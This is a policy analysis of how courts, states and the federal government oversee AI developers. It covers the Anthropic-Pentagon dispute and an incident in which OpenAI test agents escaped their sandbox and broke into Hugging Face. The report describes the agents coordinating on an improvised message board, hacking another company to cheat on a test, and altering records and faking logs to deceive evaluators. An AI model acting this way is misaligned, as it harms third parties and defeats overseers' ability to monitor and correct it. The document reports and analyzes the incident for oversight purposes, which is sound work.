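Elon Musk, who helped launch OpenAI and later founded its competitor xAI, sued it on similar grounds. He claimed that OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission as a charity by taking billions from Microsoft and planning to operate for profit. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent the claims to a jury, rejecting requests by OpenAI and Microsoft to dismiss them (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026)). One question was whether Altman had promised Musk that OpenAI would not become a for-profit company (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won't Shake Musk's Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026)).

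The trial, held that spring, had not undone the restructuring by September 2026. The nonprofit still held the special shares that let it appoint the company's directors, and OpenAI was reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner.

Testimony at the trial gave the public some rare evidence about OpenAI's internal oversight. Kolter said his committee had formally requested model delays twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He did not recall any resistance from the company. These requests changed release dates, but without knowing when or why they were made, nobody can tell whether the committee would have acted differently without the attorneys general. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization", even though the nonprofit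 has the power to halt the company's releases.

### Liability as a safety tool

The usual objection to relying on lawsuits is that they come too late. A court awards damages after somebody has been hurt, and the victim has to show who did it. A developer that trains a dangerous model with poor security may endanger millions of people, but none of them has an injury a court would compensate until something goes wrong. If someone steals the model and a terrorist uses it, it may be impossible to trace the attack to the model. And no award could make up for a catastrophe that killed a large part of the population, even if the courts were still working.

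Supporters of liability reply that its main purpose is to influence decisions before anyone is hurt. Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and reduces the chance of a $10 billion judgment from 2% to 1%. The precaution saves the company $100 million on average, so even a company that cares only about profit should take it. No regulator has to know which precaution is best, which is an advantage in a field where developers understand their models better than officials do.

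Insurance can strengthen the effect. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has reason to inspect the company, charge more for risky practices and refuse to cover the worst ones.

The calculation fails for the largest risks because a company cannot pay more than it has. If a developer could pay at most $500 billion, a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage would cost it $5 billion on average but cost society $100 billion, so the developer would have far too little reason to prevent the disaster. Insurers have limits too, and in late 2025 several asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from ordinary business policies.

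As a partial solution, the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages when a system causes a smaller accident that could easily have become a catastrophe. The damages would reflect the larger risk, and developers would pay them while they still can. But a jury would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened, and developers would have good reason to dispute every step of the estimate.

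The lawsuits so far partly support the reply. Companies that had offered chatbots to teenagers for years added safeguards within hours or months of being sued, so they do respond to legal risk. Their delay is less encouraging, since Google's employees had seen one of the dangers in 2021. The best excuse is that nobody knew until 2025 whether a court would treat a chatbot as a product. Now that judges have let such claims proceed, expected damages should influence future products more than they influenced earlier ones.

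Lawsuits may also discourage companies from looking for dangers. Garcia used the warnings of Google's own employees as evidence that Google knew about the risk, so a company might conclude that it is safer to have fewer such warnings in writing. Discovery works against this by forcing a defendant to hand over internal records, but it can only expose what somebody wrote down. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes discovery as a major reason why the California cases matter.

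Judges can issue orders to prevent further harm as well as award damages. In April 2026, a judge issued a preliminary injunction requiring OpenAI to keep blocking the ChatGPT account of an alleged stalker. According to the victim's complaint, described in Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, OpenAI's automated system had deactivated the account in August 2025, and an employee had restored it a day later. Florida has asked for a much broader order that would halt model development at OpenAI. The stalking victim could point to a specific account and a man who had already threatened her, but Florida would have to persuade a judge that an unfinished model is dangerous enough to justify stopping its training.

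## The federal government as customer and sponsor

The federal government can also influence developers without going to court or passing a law. It buys their models, offers them land for data centers, helps them get electricity and decides which countries may import American chips. This support could give officials more control over developers, but also reasons to leave them alone.

### What federal agencies buy

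The Pentagon's digital and AI office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on July 14, 2025, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). Anthropic described its award as a two-year agreement to develop prototypes. OpenAI had received its award a month earlier, and DefenseScoop noted that the Pentagon gave no details about what the company would build or for which missions.

These are small sums for the companies. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $200 million about every 26 hours.

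Civilian agencies paid almost nothing at first. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole government, secured ChatGPT for $1 per agency (GSA 2025). Anthropic offered the same price that month, according to MeriTalk. In September xAI offered 42 cents, the lowest price GSA had obtained for any such model (GSA 2025).

At these prices the companies were subsidizing the government, presumably hoping that agencies would come to rely on their products. Some now charge more. GSA's current price list has ChatGPT at 50% off normal usage charges until December 2028 and Claude at 40% off until January 2029, while Google and xAI still charge less than a dollar per agency.

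### Land, electricity, chips and loans

Data centers cost far more to build than any of these contracts brings in, so developers have more to gain from federal help with construction. On January 21, 2025, Trump hosted the announcement of Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to spend up to $500 billion of private money on American data centers. Trump offered to use emergency declarations to help the companies get electricity.

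That July he signed Executive Order 14318, which speeds up federal permits for AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts. It also directs the Commerce Department to offer financial support, such as loans, grants or tax incentives. The Energy Department then chose four of its sites for data centers, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Savannah River in South Carolina.

In November 2025 another order launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department project to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for training AI. A month later the department had agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The companies could gain access to data and experiments that they can't easily buy elsewhere.

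Chip export decisions have both helped and hurt developers. Limits on Nvidia's sales to China keep Chinese rivals short of computing power, and Anthropic has argued for strict limits. Trump loosened the limits in December 2025 by agreeing to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip in China in return for 25% of the proceeds. OpenAI has a different stake in export policy because it planned to help operate a large data center in Abu Dhabi, which could not get advanced American chips without federal licenses.

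The government has also become a shareholder in the industry's suppliers. In August 2025 it acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by turning promised subsidies into shares. It had taken no such stake in OpenAI, Anthropic or Google by the end of that year. That November the Energy Department lent $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose electricity Microsoft has agreed to buy.

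OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested the same month that a federal guarantee could make it cheaper to borrow for data centers. She withdrew the remark after an outcry, and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout for AI. But OpenAI had already sought public money in another form, asking the White House in October to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers.

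### How patronage could affect oversight

A government that sponsors an industry may regulate it gently. An administration that has promised a data center boom shares the companies' interest in speed, and an agency that has built its work around a model will be reluctant to lose access to it. Officials who came from the industry may also sympathize with it.

Several federal officials have ties to the AI industry. Sacks is a venture capitalist who advised Trump under ethics waivers that let him keep some investments in the industry. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had been an executive at Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor that also supplies training data to developers. In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives, including OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, as lieutenant colonels in its reserve. The effects of these ties are harder to show. The best example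 may be Trump's refusal to sign the first draft of his 2026 order on frontier models, reportedly after Sacks objected.

Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in safety-critical systems, saw a more direct effect in the 2025 Pentagon awards. In AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks*, Khlaaf said the military has always required independent assessment of companies' claims about such systems. The Pentagon's announcement instead presented the models' commercial use as an advantage, which Khlaaf took as a sign that nobody had assessed them properly.

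An announcement is weak evidence of how the Pentagon tests models, and records from Anthropic's later lawsuit describe substantial testing. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance only after 18 months of vetting. Before the Pentagon uses a new version of Claude, the department and outside cloud companies test its security, give it realistic tasks, and compare its behavior with that of other models and people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. None of the state frontier laws requires independent testing of this kind.

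However, the tests protect the government as a customer and don't apply to the models that Anthropic sells to the public or uses for its own research. A model can also be reliable enough for military paperwork and still be able to help a terrorist.

In January 2025, Biden signed an order offering federal land for AI data centers to companies that met security standards. It also called for evaluations of the national security risks of models developed there. In July, Trump revoked it and signed his own order, which speeds up construction but does not call for those evaluations. This is probably the clearest case of the government giving up a chance to oversee AI development it sponsors.

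Selling to the government has also reduced the models' safeguards. The commercial version of Claude can detect some harmful activity and intervene. Claude Gov, which Anthropic makes for national security agencies, only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version in 2025, it refused some prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to get around the problem. This may have been sensible, since a disease agency presumably has good reasons to ask questions that a stranger shouldn't.

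### Anthropic's two limits

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Their terms allowed some uses forbidden to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which a weapon kills without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude.

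In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Amodei explained in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law does not address what AI makes possible. Claude might also collect more information about Americans than the person using it intended.

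On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon AI contract. He met Amodei on February 24, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but set a deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27.

Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for vendors whose products could allow sabotage of sensitive systems. He would also cut the company off from the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to justify together, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second implies that it is essential.

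Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defense. According to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026), no American company had publicly received this designation before.

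Agencies began to comply within hours. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on the platform it runs for other agencies, and the State Department told staff to cancel "everything with Anthropic". More than 100 business customers contacted the company in alarm. Anthropic estimated that it could lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if the measures stood. The Pentagon therefore had far more power over Anthropic through the company's other customers than through a $200 million contract.

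OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon that same day, which shows how quickly the government could turn to another supplier. In an internal memo that The Information later published, Amodei dismissed the protections in OpenAI's agreement as "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor.

### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, and challenges to them go to different courts. Anthropic filed both cases on March 9.

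| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Year of enactment | 2010 | 2018 |
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| First ruling in 2026 | Preliminary injunction for Anthropic on March 26 | Refusal to suspend the designation on April 8 |
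| Main ruling in 2026 | Designation unlawful, August 27 | Designation lawful by 2 votes to 1, September 25 |

Judge Rita Lin's preliminary injunction stopped agencies from carrying out Trump's directive, Hegseth's wider boycott and the designation under the older law. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully switching suppliers. The government appealed but never asked for an emergency pause of the injunction.

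The D.C. Circuit was more deferential. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company, Anthropic, against the danger of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active military conflict.

In August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The government's entire rationale came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation. But the evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

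Lin concluded that the distrust came from Anthropic's public criticism, and that punishing the company for it violated the First Amendment. She was struck that Michael had emailed Amodei on March 4, the day after the formal designation, to say "I think we are very close here" about a new contract. She also found that the government should have let Anthropic respond before acting, and that Hegseth had no authority to order the wider boycott.

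The D.C. Circuit's September ruling concerned only the 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority held that this law requires no bad motive and that what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority accepted that Anthropic might have no back door into Claude, but pointed out that it shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon could not be expected to keep using an old version forever. Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the opinion, in which Judge Gregory Katsas found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorized and necessary.

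The two rulings are compatible on the statutes, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. But they conflict on the government's motive. Lin thought the government was punishing speech, while the D.C. Circuit majority thought it was reacting to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term.

Each account fits some of the facts. Anthropic had campaigned for AI regulation for years, and the government acted only after the company refused the Pentagon's terms. But the Pentagon had accepted the same two limits since it began using Claude, and had granted a security clearance while they were in force. Nobody at the Pentagon recorded a concern until the argument became public, which is odd if refusing those uses made Anthropic a security threat. Lin's account seems more convincing for the wider boycott, which went well beyond what was needed to protect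 military systems.

Politics may have played some part in the outcome. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) noted that Trump had appointed both judges who later formed the majority. Biden appointed Lin. But the dissenting judge in Washington, Karen LeCraft Henderson, is also a Republican appointee. She read the 2018 law as covering subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

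On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It warned in its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings favorable to the executive in three major cases since 2018.

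The court had not decided the petition by late November. Until it does, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can bar contractors from using it in defense work. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business, and civilian agencies can buy Claude again.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The government's case rests on the appealing principle that control of the military belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", as Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations, and contrasted "unelected tech executives" with the president and the American people. Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, but they have no say over who runs Anthropic. A vendor that can forbid surveillance could later forbid other uses, perhaps to please foreign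 customers.

The America First Policy Institute, a group that supports Trump's policies, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer 2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. As examples, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the Pentagon call them in real time whenever it needed an exception to one of the limits, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

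If Michael's account of the phone calls is accurate, the Pentagon was right to reject the idea, because an officer in the middle of an operation can't wait for a company's permission. The complaint about Venezuela is weaker, because Anthropic suggested it was a misunderstanding, Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use.

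All this is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but it doesn't justify trying to deprive Anthropic of its other customers. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition. A company that declines to sell a service has no veto over a buyer who can get the same service elsewhere. If Claude was so much better that the Pentagon had no real alternative, the objection to a company having a veto is more persuasive, but then Congress could decide whether to compel Anthropic to provide it.

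The phrase "all lawful uses" makes the contract only as protective as the law, and Anthropic objected that the law on surveillance had fallen behind. Congress could respond by passing new limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. Such limits would bind the Pentagon and every supplier, and would have a democratic legitimacy that Anthropic's terms of service lack. Without them, a company's terms may be among the few restrictions on these uses, which is uncomfortable even for people who like the terms.

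### Pressure to be less careful

If the accountability claim is right, public institutions should make developers more careful. In this case, the president and the defense secretary pushed a developer to abandon limits it had set for itself. One of those limits, on autonomous weapons, was based partly on a judgment that the technology was unreliable, which is the kind of caution institutions should encourage if the claim is right.

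Anthropic's surveillance limit has more to do with the use claim, which is about what democracies would do with powerful AI. The Pentagon never said it wanted to carry out mass surveillance, and it promised to obey the law, but it insisted that no supplier should be able to rule such surveillance out.

Courts are also public institutions, and Lin suspended most of the punishment within a month. Without that injunction, Anthropic might have had to choose between its limits and billions of dollars. This counts in favor of American institutions, but only in a limited way, because Lin protected a company's freedom to criticize the government and did not require any developer to be careful. The case arose only because Anthropic had set limits of its own.

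Other developers have good reason to accept the government's terms. Hegseth's January order covers every supplier, and Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to agree or risk designation. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

Anthropic came through the dispute fairly well, partly because the government wanted its technology. In April, the administration was discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos while defending the designation in court. The National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use Mythos, according to news reports. A developer with a less capable model would have been less protected by this demand, and would also have found it harder to pay for two lawsuits.

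The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, while both lawsuits were pending. Officials cited security, and there is no public evidence that the controls were retaliation. But the administration was by then Anthropic's customer, regulator and opponent in court, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell a safety measure from a punishment. Other developers may conclude that it is safer to stay on good terms with the president than to follow any particular safety practice.

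## OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to attack another company. OpenAI (2026) called it "an unprecedented cyber incident". California's frontier AI law, SB 53, had been in force for six months when this happened.

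### The break-in

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from attacking real systems, to measure the most they could do, and it ran the test in an environment that should have had no internet access. The models got out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them so they could cheat. One of the two models was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of the work, was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

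Many copies of these models ran at once as agents, which are programs that take long series of actions on their own. Mission Local, citing an investigation by the research nonprofit METR, reported that about 1,200 agents found a message board that agents had improvised inside OpenAI's systems, and that 700 joined the attack.

Between July 11 and July 13 the agents gained administrator-level control of part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. They also copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) counts more than 17,000 recorded actions and reports no sign of tampering with public models and datasets. The company detected the intrusion itself, stopped it and told law enforcement. It published its account on July 16 without knowing whose model was responsible. Its staff had first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, but the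 providers' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack code, so the staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

OpenAI took longer to find out. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. After a security alert on July 19 it investigated, and on July 20, a week after the intrusion ended, it realized that its own models were probably responsible. It told the public the next day. In a technical report that August, OpenAI described several earlier warnings, including these:

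- Around May 26, one of its teams noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, which staff traced to the hacking test. The team on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On July 5, after a shared system failed, staff found that agents had taken control of it. They shut it down and made repairs, and hacking tests resumed on July 7. Agents were on the internet again the next day.

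OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, it could have responded to some of these signs earlier. The automated reviewer from its commercial products might also have helped. When OpenAI later ran it on records of the incident, it flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the company had not used its monitoring tools in this test because it underestimated the model, according to *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, a Chinese news report by 杨. OpenAI therefore knew how to reduce the risk but chose not to, and no American law specifically required it to monitor its models during a test.

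OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examine the models' behavior. But their review covered only June 26 to July 13, and they agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how it handled the incident, as Mission Local found. The two groups could not establish what OpenAI's managers knew in May or why the tests continued, but an attorney general can use a subpoena to investigate both questions.

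### Whether OpenAI had to report it

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) says that California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report a "critical safety incident" and define the term identically. The same analysis therefore applies to all three laws. But only California's was in force in July, since New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027.

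Most parts of the definition require death, injury or a catastrophe. OpenAI had clearly lost control of its models, but nobody was hurt and the damage was far below the $1 billion that would count as a catastrophe.

An incident without injuries can still count, but only if it meets all three of these conditions:

1. The model uses deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
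2. It does so outside a test designed to provoke this behavior.
3. The way it does so shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

In July, Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the first condition was met, because the models might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and no public evidence showed that they had tried to hide it. In August, OpenAI reported that models sometimes tried to erase or alter their records so that the evaluator would not realize they had cheated, and that they stated this aim in their written reasoning. METR also found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This looks like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring, though a lawyer might argue that hiding a stolen answer from a grader is different from hiding an escape.

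The second condition is easier to meet than some coverage suggested, because SB 53 excludes only tests designed to elicit the deception itself. Arnold and Llerena point out that OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking on set tasks in a closed environment, and apparently never planned for an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* nevertheless describes the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

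They thought the third condition would be the hardest to satisfy. Most improvements in a model's abilities increase the potential consequences of its actions, and an intrusion with no injuries and limited financial damage is far from a catastrophe. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk mentions cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The break-in involved both, on a much smaller scale.

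California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, decided that no report was required. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told legislators on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. OpenAI and METR had not yet published their evidence of deception. A spokesperson for the office later said that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The decision is defensible, because an incident that fails any one of the conditions does not have to be reported, but the case was closer than Snow's answer implied.

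A report under these laws would have added little, because they require little more than a date and a short summary, and OpenAI published a long technical account without being ordered to. That disclosure was not entirely voluntary, since Hugging Face had already made the break-in public and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence.

The gap in the law matters more when the victim cannot identify the attacker or never notices the attack. Mission Local relayed a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May and that the company had not disclosed it. In July, KQED could find only two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, that had ever disclosed such an escape. Meta has since reported unauthorized access by its agents too. Nobody outside the other companies knows whether they have had similar incidents.

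Arnold and Llerena propose requiring developers to report loss of control and serious security failures even when nobody is hurt, and letting officials demand details. If such a rule had applied to the June 27 alert, a report would have been due by June 30 under New York's 72-hour deadline, well before the agents reached Hugging Face, or by July 12 under California's 15-day deadline, in the middle of the attack. But a company has to recognize an incident before it can report it, and OpenAI's staff had thought it safe to let the test continue.

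### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Scott Wiener wrote both of California's frontier AI bills, including SB 1047, the stronger one, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. He told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in because it gave the state several ways to act. Nathan Calvin of Encode added that it would have let the state start requiring audits and made companies do more to prevent loss of control. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years.

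California would probably have had a stronger case under SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care. The attorney general could have asked whether it was reasonable for OpenAI to restart the hacking tests two days after discovering that agents had seized an internal system. Under SB 53, the state can mostly ask whether OpenAI kept its own promises.

It is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. The bill targeted mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million, so OpenAI could have argued that its duty of care did not cover an intrusion like this one. An auditor checking once a year might also have missed the warnings that OpenAI's own staff misread. Wiener, who was then running for Congress, had an obvious interest in being proved right.

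Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs." Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the California members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, said they did not regret doing so. Khanna wants a federal regulator instead.

### What the states did

Fifteen Republican attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman on August 3 in a letter that the Iowa Attorney General (2026) sent on their behalf. They told OpenAI to preserve all relevant records, including any internal complaints about the safeguards around its tests, and to protect employees who reported wrongdoing. They also asked it to stop prompting models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it could run such tests responsibly. They suggested that OpenAI might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws, but did not announce a lawsuit (Fox Business, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's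 Altman to preserve records*).

No court order backed the request to stop testing, and OpenAI had already blocked the particular test two weeks earlier. A long halt would also reduce safety, because a developer that doesn't measure its models' hacking abilities knows less about what safeguards they need.

Alabama followed with a subpoena on August 24 for documents to establish whether OpenAI had broken the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Unlike the letter, a subpoena is compulsory, so it could produce the internal records that METR and Redwood agreed not to seek. Neither Alabama nor Montana, whose attorney general also signed the August letter, is known to have published findings.

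Consumer protection law fits this case poorly because Hugging Face's losses did not come from a misleading advertisement and the prototype was never on sale. A state can still argue that OpenAI misled its customers by presenting itself as a careful company. Iowa went further in its October lawsuit by challenging how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. In California, Bonta announced an investigation of the break-in before he sued in November. Neither case had a reported ruling by early December.

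Florida asked for the most drastic remedy. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, had already sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, accusing the company of ignoring safety warnings about ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). A federal judge later sent the case back to state court, Dickerson reported in mid-September in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026).

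On September 28, Uthmeier asked a court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction. It would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). He also asked the court to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT and to stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

Besides the Hugging Face break-in, Uthmeier cited attempts by OpenAI's agents to hack US government websites and their unauthorized access to an Australian health department site. He also relied on an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behavior. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) says that most of those investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm.

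Uthmeier argued that OpenAI had itself endorsed restraint: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." Altman had discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs at a staff meeting that September, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), but this did not commit OpenAI to pausing alone. OpenAI's spokesperson made a similar point in reply to Florida, saying that the company wanted policies for the entire industry.

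The request has other weaknesses. Florida's lawsuit is about ChatGPT, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models that OpenAI was still testing internally. A county judge would also have to decide what counts as an independent guardrail and supervise research on the other side of the country. If the judge granted the order, it would be the strongest constraint any American institution has placed on a frontier developer. OpenAI has kept releasing new models since September, so no such order appears to be in force.

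### The federal response

The federal government did much less in public. The White House planned to meet AI companies on August 4, but the meeting was to review the framework required by Trump's June executive order. Mission Local reported that members of Congress demanded records from OpenAI with little success. The Senate blocked bills that the incident had prompted.

OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same, Americans would probably call it cyber-espionage and a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But that law generally requires intentional access, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack. No federal charge or penalty against OpenAI over the break-in is publicly known.

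Calvin compared OpenAI with a California lettuce grower that withdrew its lettuce while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) investigated an outbreak of illness. The FDA has inspectors and can order unsafe food off the market, but no federal agency has equivalent powers over AI models.

The Commerce Department had improvised such a power against Anthropic in June, but it took no known similar step against OpenAI after an actual break-in. This may be because OpenAI's prototype was not on sale and the company had already locked it away. Still, the contrast suggests that federal action depends more on what officials choose to do than on how serious an event is.

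### What OpenAI did itself

OpenAI blocked the hacking test on July 20. By July 23 it had shut down nearly all work with the prototype's family of models and restricted access to their weights, and on July 25 it stopped training the prototype.

A broader slowdown followed. On August 18, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training efforts and shifted resources toward safety. OpenAI's post from the same day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, attributes the decision to the Hugging Face incident and to preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework.

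OpenAI had paused only reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and only on its newest models intended for release. After two weeks it resumed part of this work but left its largest planned run on hold, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), another Chinese news report. New monitoring systems were meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. OpenAI estimated that they would use about 20% as much computing power as the model activity they monitored.

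Altman still expected to release new models soon and said the delay would affect later ones. By September 11, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra, and demand was so high that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. So the pause delayed Astra's release only briefly, if at all.

By the end of September, Walker and Lotz reported, OpenAI had announced a pause in training its most capable models until it had better safeguards and had improved the models' alignment, or how well their behavior matches what the company intends. Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because it fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. Shelving it did not stop OpenAI from releasing a more advanced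 model soon afterwards. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* recorded the release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

### Why OpenAI slowed down

OpenAI took the first steps before the attorneys general wrote to it, so legal pressure does not explain them well. The company had good reasons of its own to act quickly. By July 19, the agents had also taken control of parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

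The law might have had more to do with the August pause. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards during development as well as before release once a model reaches the critical level. If OpenAI had kept training Astra without those safeguards, California might have had a case under SB 53, though it is unclear whether the state could have enforced this framework or only the weaker one from May. Altman gave a different explanation. According to 杨, he said that no single event had been decisive and that a series of research findings had shown varying degrees of misalignment.

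OpenAI took the legal risk seriously. Its outside lawyers took part in the response and worked with experts including the security firm CrowdStrike. Hiring investigators to assist lawyers can help a company keep the investigators' findings confidential in later lawsuits. The threat of litigation may therefore have made OpenAI both more careful and less open.

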